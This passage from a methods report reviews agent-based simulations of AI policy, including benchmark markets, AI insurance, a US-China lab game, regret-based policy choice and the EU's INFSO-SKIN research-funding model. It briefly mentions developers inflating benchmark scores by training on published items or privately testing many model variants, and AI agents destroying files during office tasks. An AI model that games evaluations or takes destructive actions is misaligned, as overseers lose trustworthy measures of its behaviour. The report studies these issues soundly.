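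More seriously, the simulation leaves out the main reason for keeping items private, which is that a real developer can train on published questions and score higher than its system's skill warrants. In the simulation, a public score is true skill plus some noise, so nobody can inflate it this way. Dave and colleagues treat memorisation as one of several reasons why the public and private mixes differ, but a different mix only changes which skills count. The result therefore doesn't support publishing test items, but it does give evaluators a reason to check whether their private items test the same skills as their public ones.

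Developers in the simulation also can't delay a release because of their own safety tests, copy a rival's model by training on its outputs, or hide a dangerous discovery. Consumers can't run their own tests or use several systems at once. The regulator has no whistleblowers and no foreign counterpart, and no company enters or leaves the market. Dave and colleagues list most of these omissions themselves and say that they don't affect the question about private items. This seems wrong for one omission they list, selective contamination of public benchmarks, because private items are supposed to prevent it.

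### Checks on the model

Dave and colleagues rate the 12 main assumptions behind the result by how well evidence supports them. They class only one as calibrated, the three-month delay before private scores appear. Even that number is based on how often leading AI companies improve their best scores, not on how often evaluators publish. The other assumptions rest on looser evidence or the researchers' judgement, so they claim only that the direction and order of effects are right. They say the best test would be predicting new real-world data, which is not possible here.

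In the simulation, a developer loses market share for a long time after a critical incident, much as Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes. The 737's share of combined deliveries of the 737 and its Airbus rival fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020, then rose to 31% in 2024. Dave and colleagues drew on this case when they designed the recovery, so the resemblance isn't evidence for the model.

Other features emerged that no rule specified. The developer that most resembles OpenAI ended with between 7% and 81% of the market across 50 language-model runs, depending largely on when its first critical incident happened. Anyone who compared two policies using one run of each could easily mistake the effect of an early incident for the effect of a policy.

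The language model adds randomness of its own. In one test, a cheap and powerful open model appeared in month 25, and four of the five other developers then raised research's share of their budgets by 3 to 9 percentage points. When Dave and colleagues repeated the test three times, once with the same random seed as the original, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, with no consistent direction. They rightly drew no conclusion about how developers respond.

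They also removed parts of the market one at a time. Without incidents, the leading developer ended with 78 to 82% of the market, compared with 59 to 74% in the matching runs with incidents. Removing the regulator, the news outlet, the funders or the open-model developer had effects on market concentration that were small or changed direction between runs. More runs might reveal a consistent effect, but so far there is no evidence that the model's regulator affects concentration.

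### Language models against written rules

The two versions of the simulation agree on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The exception is Adversarial Robustness, where the change is close to zero in both. Dave and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the result doesn't depend on how a language model reasons. That is fair, but the agreement is also nearly guaranteed, because both versions use the same scoring formula and the same 80% focus on benchmarks, and the developers' decisions have little influence on the result.

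The developers played by language models reason about private testing. Those run on Claude mention it in about a third of their monthly plans, often to explain why their scores haven't moved. The written rules can't represent this reasoning, but they produce almost the same gaps.

Decisions matter more in a second experiment, in which the evaluator sells developers extra attempts at a benchmark and early access to new ones. Dave and colleagues had in mind Meta's private testing of 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. They measured market concentration by summing the squares of the market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1. Selling attempts raised concentration by 0.041 under written rules and lowered it by 0.029 with the language model. Neither figure is reliable, because the increase could easily be chance and the decrease comes from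 two pairs of runs.

Developers spent 20 to 24% of their budgets on safety when Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions, and 26 to 32% when GPT-5.5 did. The pattern on private items held for both models, but conclusions about safety spending could depend on which model is used.

### A market for AI insurance

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulate the customers' side of the market in more detail. Their model follows 300 firms for 300 days. The firms can buy AI from four vendors and insure against losses from AI failures with four private insurers or an insurer of last resort. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, does the bargaining and decides whether each firm adopts AI, renews its contract and seeks insurance. Formulas set the insurers' prices.

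The model bases its losses on incidents recorded while an AI agent attempted 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and clearing out old files. Automatic checks found incidents in 5,796 of the tasks. The model assumes a base cost for each incident, ranging from $300 for an incomplete task to $12,000 for destroying files. It then scales these amounts to each firm and can multiply the worst losses by up to 13.

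Yuan and colleagues ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and the same task failures. They then replaced the language model with written rules, but only in the market with insurance. The averages at the end were:

| | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Written rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 74.97% | 84.38% | 75.84% |
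| Firms with insurance | 0% | 82.14% | 41.42% |
| Bankrupt firms out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

With the language model, insurance seems to speed up adoption more than it raises the final level. Over the whole run, the share of firms using AI was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with insurance, but by the last day the gap had shrunk to about 9 points. It might have shrunk further in a longer run.

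Insurance also cut the serious losses that firms bore themselves, from $4.64 million to $3.08 million. But total losses probably rose. Adding the $4.70 million that insurers paid out gives about $7.8 million, roughly two thirds more than without insurance. More firms were using AI, for longer, so more went wrong. The firms may still have been better off, because their AI also made them money, but the simulation leaves out harm to anyone else.

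Part of the rise in adoption is built into the code. The language model scores each firm's readiness to adopt AI, and the program accepts a decision to adopt only if the score clears a threshold that Yuan and colleagues set by formula. Without an insurance market, the formula discounts the influence of neighbouring firms that use AI by 20%. Adding a market reduces this discount and also lowers the threshold slightly. This makes adoption easier as soon as insurance exists, before any insurer has paid a claim. A similar term makes insured firms less prone to panic after a loss, another benefit that Yuan and colleagues report.

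### What survives when rules replace the language model

When written rules replace the language model, about three quarters of firms still use AI, but insurance coverage falls and more firms go bankrupt. Firms suffer 79 serious uninsured losses under written rules, compared with 7 under the language model. The market with written rules and insurance is much like the language-model market without insurance.

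Yuan and colleagues report no rule-based run without insurance, so their results don't show whether insurance has an effect under written rules. Without it, adoption might have been even lower and bankruptcies higher. The comparison shows that the benefit depends on how many firms buy insurance, and that number differs by a factor of two between the two kinds of decision-maker.

There is little reason to treat either figure as realistic. Yuan and colleagues set the rule for buying insurance so that the market would not collapse to zero coverage, and a lower cut-off would presumably have produced more buyers. The firms in the language-model simulation bought insurance in 97% of cases where they used AI, which seems high for a voluntary product. Data on how many real firms buy such policies would be more informative than another simulation.

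Two of the checks on the model's behaviour only confirm rules that the code enforces, namely that firms see just three vendors at a time and reconsider a contract only when it expires. Yuan and colleagues also ran 14 tests, changing one setting at a time, and insurance raised adoption in all of them, by 3.85 to 12.59 percentage points. But they used a single random seed, so chance may explain some differences between tests better than the network does. The rise was 5.92 points under standard settings, 12.59 when firms had fewer neighbours to learn from and 12.21 when they had more.

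The model also makes insurance easier than it would be in practice. Insured firms take as much care as uninsured ones, and insurers pay valid claims before the program checks whether a firm has gone bankrupt. The model also has no faults that affect all of a vendor's customers at once. With only four vendors, one bad update could produce claims from a large part of the market and exhaust the insurers' capital. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose tests of delayed claims and shared failures.

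The model also does not test the argument that insurers would make AI developers more careful. Firms pay higher premiums if they choose a riskier vendor, but the vendors never change their products in response.

### Adding countries

A proof-of-concept simulation from 2026 places four AI labs under two governments, the United States and China, whereas neither of the previous markets has more than one. The labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each played by its own language model. Each turn lasts a year, and a lab can take up to two of seven actions per turn, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a rival's influence. The labs can also send each other short messages. Panels of three language models check the moves and score the outcome.

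In dozens of three-turn games, labs tended to become more open after news of a breakthrough in AI alignment and to gather resources after governments took more control of AI. Games in which labs exchanged messages ended with higher scores for general prosperity.

These runs show that the program works and that the models react to news in their prompts, but they can't show that communication would make a real race safer. The prosperity score is the opinion of language models made by three of the competing companies. The simulated labs always tell the truth about their actions, and they can't choose to do safety research or enter a binding agreement. They showed more restraint when the designers gave good behaviour more weight in the scoring, so the scoring rule could account for any cooperation. The designers say that three turns are too few to reveal a long-term equilibrium.

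### More actors, more assumptions

The argument for a large simulation is that policies often work through actors that a small model leaves out. In the race game, an unsafe developer loses at most its own earnings. In the evaluation market, an incident also drives away customers, deters funders and shrinks next year's research budget. A regulator setting a fine would want to know how much the developer already loses through the market.

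But each new actor needs behaviour rules, and the modeller has to choose the numbers in them. The race game has so few settings that a reader can work out by hand where behaviour changes from safe to unsafe. The evaluation market has dozens, and Dave and colleagues say they can't test all combinations. Ten uncertain numbers with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and running each combination ten times with the language model would cost between about $600,000 and $1.2 million.

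The same search would cost around $1,000 with written rules, which is a good reason to build a rule-based version of any large simulation, even if the language model seems more lifelike. Researchers could search the rule-based version for settings that reverse a conclusion, then test those settings in the more expensive language-model runs. Yuan and colleagues already have the rules they would need, and the obvious first run is the one without insurance, which is missing.

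A simulation's size is also less of an advantage once researchers understand its result. Dave and colleagues simulated 40 months of competition among dozens of actors, yet their finding about private test items could be reduced to a sum over six skills. They needed the full simulation to learn which skills would end up strong, but an evaluator who can estimate the skills of real systems could calculate the sum without simulating the regulator, the funders or the press.

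## How policy options are compared and scored

Chance can affect a simulation's results more than policy does. In one run of the market that Dave and colleagues simulate, a single critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points. Because such incidents happen by chance, a researcher who compared one run with audits to one without would learn almost nothing about the effect of audits. Repeating the runs addresses this problem, but it doesn't resolve uncertainty about unknown inputs, such as the probability of a setback, or disagreement about which outcome is best.

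### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers measure each policy against a baseline version of the simulation. The obvious choice is a simulation of the world as it is now, and Dave and colleagues built one for AI benchmarks, with eight public, three partly private and two fully private. For their main result, however, they compared a market with 13 public benchmarks to one with 13 private ones, because the realistic mix would have confused the effect of privacy with the peculiarities of whichever benchmarks happened to be private. A government considering a reform would also want a comparison against the realistic mix, because its reform would start from there.

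The researcher changes one policy at a time and leaves everything else alone. If they add an audit scheme and a bigger fine together, they can't tell which one worked. But some policies work only in combination; a fine, for example, does nothing unless somebody inspects. To test two policies both separately and together, a researcher can run four versions of the simulation: neither policy, each one alone, and both.

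Varying a policy's strength also helps check whether its apparent effect is due to chance. Dave and colleagues tried private test items that matched the skills in the public ones exactly, fairly closely and less closely. As the match loosened, each benchmark's gap between score and user satisfaction moved steadily in one direction, which would be less likely to happen by chance.

Each version has to run with many random seeds. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe a way to determine how many are enough. The researcher produces 20 batches of runs under the same settings and calculates the probability that a random run from one batch gives a higher result than a random run from another, counting ties as half. If the batches are large enough, this probability stays close to 0.5. A value above 0.56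 suggests they are too small. That cut-off is a convention from psychology, and a researcher looking for a small policy effect may need many more runs.

### The same luck for every policy

Suppose the number of incidents in a run has a standard deviation of 10 under either of two policies. If the runs are independent, the researcher needs about 800 of each to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain how to manage with fewer. If X and Y are the results under the two policies, then

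variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y.

The covariance between two policies' results is high if a run that goes badly under one policy also goes badly under the other. Giving both policies the same random events makes this more likely. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs estimate the difference between the policies about as precisely as 800 independent pairs.

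Modellers usually try to give both runs the same chance events by starting them from the same seed, but this is not enough. A seed fixes a list of random numbers, which the program uses in order. If a policy makes the program draw one extra number, every later event receives a number that would have gone to a different event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine. The program draws a number for each recipient to check whether the vaccine protects them, although it never does. The extra draws shift all the later ones, so different people infect one another and the placebo appears to have changed the epidemic. In a simulated AI market, a powerless audit could shift the draws in the same way and move the leader's first critical incident from month 25 to month 5.

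The remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "developer 3, incident check, month 25". That check then uses the same number under every policy. If the number is 0.10, an incident happens when its probability is 12% but not when a policy has cut that probability to 8%.

Klein and colleagues tested such matching in a simulation of a treatment for severe bleeding after childbirth. When the treatment reached 10% of women, matching cut the number of runs needed to measure the effect on deaths by a factor of 38 compared with reusing the seed. The reduction was only a factor of 3 when the treatment reached 90% of women, because the effect was then easier to see even without matching. In a simulation of HIV prevention, many pairs of runs that only shared a seed wrongly showed the programme causing infections, and matching removed most of these errors.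 It cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 24 for effects after five years, but only 1.4 for effects after 50 years, by which time the programme had affected nearly everyone.

Matching is therefore most useful for modest policies over short periods, and many AI policy proposals are of this kind. It works less well when language models play the actors, because the program can repeat the events around them but not their replies.

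### Covering the uncertain inputs

The simplest way to handle an unknown input is to vary it while holding the others fixed, but this can miss effects that depend on two inputs together. In the short race game, imitating developers work unsafely when the chance of a setback, p, is 0.5 and the speed advantage, s, is 1.5. They still do if only p rises to 0.75 or only s falls to 1.2, but they work safely if both changes happen together.

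Trying every combination avoids this problem but quickly becomes too expensive. Latin hypercube sampling is a compromise that Michael McKay and colleagues introduced in 1979. The researcher decides on a number of input sets, divides the range of each input into that many equally probable bands, and uses each band exactly once, pairing the bands at random. Four input sets for the race game might look like this:

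| Input set | p comes from | s comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.75 to 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.25 to 1.5 |

The computer then picks a random value within each band. With four bands per input, covering every combination would take 16 sets of values for two inputs and over a million for ten. The Latin hypercube method doesn't itself require more sets as inputs are added, but *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemic Models* (2025) gives a minimum of more than four thirds of the number of inputs. That minimum is probably far too low for a model in which behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold.

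*Parameter space exploration of ecological models* (2012) points out that the bands prevent samples from crowding some parts of a range and neglecting others, as can happen with plain random sampling. But the random pairing may put high values of p with high values of s, and the researcher then can't tell which caused a result. It is worth checking for this and reshuffling if necessary.

Modelers should test every policy with the same input sets and random events. Four policies, 200 input sets and 20 random seeds make 16,000 runs, which take little computation if the agents follow written rules but a lot if a language model chooses their actions.

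### Averages and spreads

An average over all those runs can mislead. If a policy prevents five incidents under 90% of the input sets and causes 30 extra incidents under the other 10%, it prevents 1.5 on average and looks mildly helpful. A policymaker would want to know about the 10% and what those input sets have in common.

Results also vary because of chance and because the value of p is uncertain, and a researcher should report these two sources of variation separately. Adding seeds can make the uncertainty due to chance arbitrarily small but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about p, so a narrow error bar around a result for a single value of p reflects only how well the researcher knows the model. For paired runs, it also helps to report the share of pairs in which the policy did better, as Dave and colleagues do for private benchmarks.

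### Deep uncertainty

Averaging over input sets requires an assumption about how likely each one is. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers don't know these probabilities, or can't agree on them or on the right model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty. It recommends that they have the means to act early, adjust quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems.

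Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing a policy that does tolerably well across many assumptions rather than one that is ideal under a single forecast. Marchau, Walker and colleagues present five such methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, including robust decision making. In robust decision making, as RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it, analysts run the proposed policies through many scenarios and use statistics to find the clusters of scenarios in which a policy fails. Decision-makers then change the policy or judge whether the weakness is worth fixing, and the cycle repeats until they settle on a policy.

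David Robalino and Robert Lempert applied this approach to an agent-based model in 2000 to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. They found 1,611 combinations of 30 uncertain inputs that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but the emissions these combinations projected for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The forecast remained very uncertain after calibration, but the comparison was still useful because using a tax and a subsidy together performed well across the range.

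Proponents want to do the same for AI governance, using an agent-based model of developers, governments and the public. The uncertain inputs would include the pace of AI progress and the strength of public pushback, and the policies would include audits, licences and monitoring of the chip supply. A computer would search for promising combinations of policies and retest them in tens of thousands of scenarios. No full analysis of this kind seems to have appeared yet. Its results would still depend on the modeller's rules for how agents behave and on the ranges chosen for the uncertain inputs. If those ranges include every conceivable scenario, a far-fetched one may determine the result.

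### Regret

"Tolerably well" needs a definition before a computer can search for it. One common choice is based on regret, the amount a decision-maker loses by not having picked the best policy for the situation that turns out to be real:

regret of a policy = payoff of the best policy in that situation − payoff of the policy chosen.

The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace it to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 as an alternative to maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst case. Savage thought maximin too pessimistic, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that maximin is often too conservative for climate policy. Neither rule needs probabilities, but a Bayesian decision-maker would assign them anyway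 and maximise the expected payoff.

The short race game with s = 1.5 shows how regret works. The calculation below is original to this report. Suppose enforcement makes an unsafe developer forfeit any prize with probability 0.75, and nobody else receives the forfeited prize. Payoffs are per developer, in units of B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds.

Without enforcement, imitators work unsafely at every value of p below, and each earns 0.75(1 − p). With enforcement, an unsafe developer keeps only a quarter of its expected payoff. At p = 0.2, unsafe developers in an evenly split population would average 0.225 and safe ones 0.25, so safe work spreads and everyone ends up earning 0.50. Safe work has a larger advantage at higher values of p.

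| p | Payoff without enforcement | Payoff with enforcement | Regret without enforcement | Regret with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |

If a regulator believes that p is either 0.2 or 0.5, the largest regret is 0.10 with enforcement and 0.125 without it, so the rule selects enforcement. If the plausible values are 0.2 and 0.4, the largest regret is 0.10 with enforcement and 0.05 without it, so the rule selects no enforcement. The choice switches to enforcement when the higher value passes about 0.47. Dominitz and Manski warn that a choice can depend heavily on which situations the decision-maker considers possible. Here it depends on whether the higher value is 0.4 or 0.5, which no regulator could determine with confidence.

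Maximin would choose enforcement in both cases, because 0.50 is higher than either 0.375 or 0.45. A simple average agrees with minimax regret in both cases, as it always does with two policies and two situations. The two rules disagree once a third possible value, p = 0.25, is added to 0.2 and 0.5. The average payoff without enforcement rises to 0.5125, above 0.50, but the largest regrets don't change. An average can therefore change because the analyst lists more situations of one kind, whereas minimax regret depends only on each policy's largest regret.

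The same method can handle disagreement about the model itself. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy for each of 100 versions of a climate-economy model, tests those policies across the versions, and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. A study of AI policy could likewise treat different behaviour rules as versions of the model. Under a best-response rule, for instance, an industry that starts out unsafe would stay unsafe despite the enforcement above, since a lone safe developer would still lose every race. At p = 0.2 each developer would then earn 0.15 instead of 0.60, a regret of 0.45. A regulator who took that possibility seriously would reject this form of enforcement, or redesign it so that a safe rival receives the forfeited prize.

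### Counting harm to outsiders

So far the example counts only developers' earnings. Suppose a developer's unsafe work also costs outsiders D with probability p, in the same units. At p = 0.2, society's payoff without enforcement is 0.60 − 0.2D. A safe developer earns 0.5, so safety is better for society once D exceeds 0.5. Enforcement is then better at every value of p in the table, and the regulator no longer needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

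A much smaller harm changes the decision when p is either 0.2 or 0.4. The largest regret is 0.05 + 0.4D without enforcement and 0.10 − 0.2D with it. These are equal when D is about 0.083, a sixth of what a safe developer earns. Counting outsiders therefore affects the decision here more than choosing between averages and regret does.

The calculation leaves out the cost of enforcement, which could easily reverse the first result. When p is 0.2 or 0.5 and there is no harm to outsiders, enforcement loses its advantage if it costs more than 0.0125 per developer, or 2.5% of a safe developer's earnings. The case against enforcement at p = 0.2 is also fragile because it depends on counting earnings per round.

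### Searching combinations of policies

Governments usually choose packages of measures, and they care about more than one outcome. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) search for packages of measures to counter three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the measures, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone allow more than two billion combinations.

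Each package gets the score

α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public preference,

where α, β and γ are weights that the user sets. The four researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves, while members of the public rated how much they agreed with it and how urgent it was. The search is a genetic algorithm, which starts with random packages, builds new ones by mixing those that score well, makes occasional random changes, and stops when the scores no longer improve.

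The table gives averages across the three harms. The fall in severity is on a five-point scale.

| Weights on harm reduction, cost and public preference | Measures chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |

The weights affect both which measures the search chooses and how many. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs included at least one measure that an expert had judged unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Going from three measures to eleven increased the reduction in severity only from 1.67 to 1.76.

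Equal weights produce small packages partly because the formula adds up the costs of the measures but averages their popularity. A second measure therefore always adds cost, and it lowers the popularity score unless the public likes it at least as much as the first. Barnett and colleagues designed the formula this way to avoid rewarding packages that include everything. They apply the equal weights after rescaling each component by how much it varies among random packages, so a user who cares equally about harm and cost might not want those weights.

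The harm scores are a language model's predictions of perceived harm. For each policy package, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and OpenAI's o3-mini predicts how severe and widespread people would judge the harm to be in each version. On 18 test stories, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how many people were affected. Two Claude models gave lower ratings overall but similar changes between the original and rewritten stories. This is decent evidence that the method captures how people react to a story, but not that the measures would work. A model asked to add a policy to a story may also tend to write a happier ending. Rewriting the stories with a placebo measure that could not help would show how much of the drop in predicted harm comes from this tendency.

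Repeated searches with the same weights often found different packages with similar scores, so a government should not rely heavily on the package from any one search. Some measures recurred, such as transparency from technology companies about the data they collect, which appeared in 69% of the final packages against political manipulation. Barnett and colleagues present the results as a starting point for deliberation, which seems the right use for them.

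No company in their method decides whether to comply or looks for a way around the rules, so the method is not an agent-based model. An agent-based model could supply the harm scores instead, and the same search could then cover policy packages that simulated companies try to evade. The user would still have to choose the weights.

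## Use in technology policy: the European Commission's research funding model

The European Commission ordered an agent-based model, INFSO-SKIN, to compare options for Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. The model covers the part of the programme that funds research on information and communication technology. The Commission gave the modellers detailed records of its previous programme, Framework 7. Modellers in the neighbouring field of AI governance lack comparable data, and most of their simulations were not ordered by a government.

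### What the Commission wanted to know

The client was the evaluation unit of the Commission's department for information society and media. For years it had paid for studies that mapped which organisations worked together on funded projects. Ahrweiler (2016), in *Agent-based simulation for science, technology, and innovation policy*, recalls that officials grew dissatisfied with these maps. Maps from different years showed that the network had changed but not why, and they could not show what an untried policy would do. The unit therefore hired Petra Ahrweiler, Nigel Gilbert and Andreas Pyka, who had been developing a model of innovation networks called SKIN since the late 1990s.

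Settling the questions took about six months of a 12-month contract, partly because the officials disagreed about what to ask. They chose five: what would happen if the rules stayed the same, if the programme covered more or fewer themes, if it paid for larger or smaller projects, if it had more or less money, and if it attracted more small firms.

### What each actor knows

The actors are universities and research institutes, large firms, and small and medium-sized firms. Each has a list of units of knowledge, and every unit consists of four numbers:

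- a research direction, from 0 for pure theory to 9 for entirely applied work;
- a capability, which stands for a field such as telecommunications;
- an ability, which stands for a specialism within that field;
- a level of expertise.

A small firm that makes network equipment might hold the unit (8, 412, 2.5, 6), meaning fairly applied work in field 412, specialism 2.5, at level 6. Universities and large firms have long and varied lists of such units, while small firms have short lists, which also limit them to one or two partnerships at a time.

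### From a call for proposals to a patent

Each step of the simulation represents a month, and funding follows a cycle:

1. The simulated Commission publishes a call, which states the type of project, the capabilities it wants, the money available and how applied the research should be. Applicants have six months.
2. An actor that wants to apply asks its former partners to join, then their former partners, and finally actors picked at random. Those with none of the requested capabilities, or no spare capacity, decline.
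3. The group submits a proposal if it covers enough of the capabilities.
4. The Commission ranks the eligible proposals by average expertise and funds the best. If two tie, it prefers the one with more of the requested capabilities, and if they still tie, it picks at random.
5. The winners work together for about three years. Every three months, teams within a project try to produce a paper or a patent. A patent is more likely if their work is applied and their capabilities are varied. Partners also gain expertise and learn capabilities from one another.

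Because eligible proposals are ranked by their average expertise level, a broader range of skills can count against a proposal. For example, a proposal whose units have expertise levels of 8, 7 and 6 scores 7. If a fourth partner adds a unit at level 3, the score drops to 6, even if the call asked for that partner's capability.

### Rules that favour small firms and small projects

Ten capabilities in each theme are "rare", and at the start only small firms have them. The modellers assumed this on the grounds that new knowledge most often enters the system through small, sophisticated companies, which may well be true. Because of this assumption, the model can't be used to test whether small firms bring knowledge that nobody else has. The assumption also makes small firms valuable partners, because an applicant that needs a rare capability has to find a small firm, at least until other actors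 have learned it.

The costing formula favours small projects. A project's grant is

rate per partner per month × number of partners × number of months.

In the model, a project with six partners costs half as much as one with twelve, so the same budget funds twice as many projects. The rules for producing papers and patents do not include the size of the grant, so paying each partner more does not improve the research. In reality, some research needs expensive equipment or a large team, and a policy of funding many cheap projects would make that research harder to do.

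### Fitting the model to Framework 7

Ahrweiler reports that the Commission's records covered 1,183 projects, 3,783 organisations and 11,244 participations between 2007 and 2012. The modellers built the starting network from the projects in the first call. They split each very large organisation, such as the French research body CNRS, into several actors.

The records left out organisations that had applied unsuccessfully, so the modellers added an estimated 3,000 actors. In the simulation about half of all proposals win funding, compared with about a fifth in reality. The modellers argue that this doesn't matter because only the funded projects need to match reality. This argument is reasonable for questions about who works with whom, but less so for predictions of how many organisations will apply.

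The table compares the records with the average of 15 simulation runs. Clustering measures how often an organisation's partners also partner with each other.

| | Large projects, records | Large projects, simulation | Small projects, records | Small projects, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and institutes taking part | 599 | 570 | 786 | 810 |
| Large firms taking part | 458 | 501 | 522 | 692 |
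| Small firms taking part | 462 | 520 | 747 | 805 |
| Projects | 209 | 207 | 644 | 592 |
| Partners per project | 15.4 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Length in months | 41.2 | 41.0 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Clustering | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The overall match is good, and far closer than anything available for AI policy. But some of it is automatic; for instance, the modellers set the length of projects, which is identical in every run. The fit is worse for small projects, where the simulation has a third too many large firms and too little clustering. The modellers also used the same six calls to calibrate and check the model, so the match doesn't show how well it would predict a new programme.

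The records contain nothing about how much the participants learned from each other. The modellers see the ability to observe such things as an advantage of simulation. It lets them compare policies by their effect on learning, but nobody can check the simulated amounts of learning against the real ones.

### The experiments and their results

The modellers first extended the Framework 7 rules into the Horizon 2020 period. Proposals for large projects rose from 348 to 622 and funded projects from 207 to 311, so the success rate fell from about 60% to 50%. The number of small firms in large projects grew by 17%, faster than the number of large firms or universities. Because the average expertise in proposals fell from 5.1 to 4.8, tougher competition would not necessarily raise the quality of funded projects, although the modellers inferred from the extra rejections that it would.

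They then changed one part of the policy at a time.

In the simulations, adding a ninth research theme or removing one of the eight made almost no difference to who took part or how the network looked. According to Ahrweiler, officials had expected much larger changes. The modellers concluded that the choice of themes could be purely political, as long as the changes stayed modest.

The simulated organisations' very broad knowledge probably explains this result. In the baseline, an average of 73% of participants in large projects had a capability from any given funded theme, and 71% had one from the unfunded ninth theme. Changing the list of themes therefore hardly affects who can apply. The themes are also interchangeable blocks of numbers, so the model can't show whether a particular subject deserves funding.

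**Size and cost of projects.** Smaller projects led to many more proposals, projects and participants, and to more exchange of knowledge. Larger projects had the opposite effect and pushed small firms to the edge of the network. The rise in the number of projects follows from the costing formula. Halving the size of projects and doubling their number leaves the total number of places unchanged, so the number of participants rose because those places went to a wider group of organisations. Raising the monthly budget of each project attracted no extra participants and reduced the exchange of knowledge, since the programme could afford fewer projects.

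Changing the total budget had largely predictable effects. A cut of 10% led to more proposals competing for fewer projects, while an increase of 10% led to more projects, more exchange of knowledge and closer links between project groups.

**Small firms.** When the modellers put more small firms into the starting population, more of them won funding, partly in place of universities and large firms. The number of projects did not change significantly. Ahrweiler writes that the extra firms did disproportionately well and improved the measures of knowledge, which supported the officials who wanted to recruit more small firms, rather than their colleagues who doubted that it was worth the cost.

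This is probably the least convincing of the four results. Small firms start with skills that nobody else has, so their being useful is no surprise. The experiment also leaves out the Commission's actual problem, which was that small firms found it hard to take part despite years of effort to attract them. The model starts with the extra firms already there, so it can't show which incentive would bring them in or whether the benefits would cover its cost.

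### What the Commission did with the findings

The modellers reported their findings in late 2011 and discussed them with officials at a workshop. *Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2018) states that the results "ultimately informed the design of Horizon 2020". The University of Surrey's *Simulating Knowledge in Innovation Networks*, written to demonstrate the impact of its research, also mentions evidence of influence. Neither source identifies a rule that the Commission changed because of the model.

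Surrey quotes a 2013 Commission document that cites the study. In the quoted passage, the Commission credits past programmes with bringing different kinds of organisation together, but does not discuss the options for Horizon 2020. The formal feedback to the modellers confirmed only that they had fulfilled their contract. Ahrweiler's account of the argument over small firms is better evidence of use, although it comes from one of the modellers and describes a discussion rather than a decision.

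The timing also left the study little room to influence the main design. The Commission had decided in June 2011 to merge its research and innovation programmes, and it published its proposal for Horizon 2020 on 30 November. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), which accompanied the proposal, includes two econometric models, NEMESIS and DEMETER, in its list of the kinds of evidence used, but not INFSO-SKIN. The study could still have affected later, smaller decisions, such as the size of projects in individual calls.

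The European Commission used NEMESIS, rather than INFSO-SKIN, to estimate how research funding would affect GDP and employment. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2011) compares four options: keeping the existing programmes, simplifying them, merging them into Horizon 2020, or returning the money to national governments. It estimates that by 2030 the merger would add 0.53% to GDP and 0.21% to employment, compared with keeping the existing programmes. INFSO-SKIN could not produce these estimates because it does not include wages or national economies. Its modellers also had not tested a budget close to the proposed one, which was 46% larger than comparable earlier funding.

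The Commission was also familiar with NEMESIS, having already used it to assess Framework 7, according to the European Commission's *Information on Econometric Modelling Used in the Report (NEMESIS)* (2011). Gilbert and colleagues observe that policymakers may rely on widely accepted kinds of evidence when a decision is risky. They also admit that in their own project the clients met the modellers only at the beginning, middle and end of the model's development, that some of these officials changed jobs, and that those who remained understood the model poorly. The officials wanted policy recommendations, but the modellers thought they should only test options the officials proposed.

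### Whether the forecasts were right

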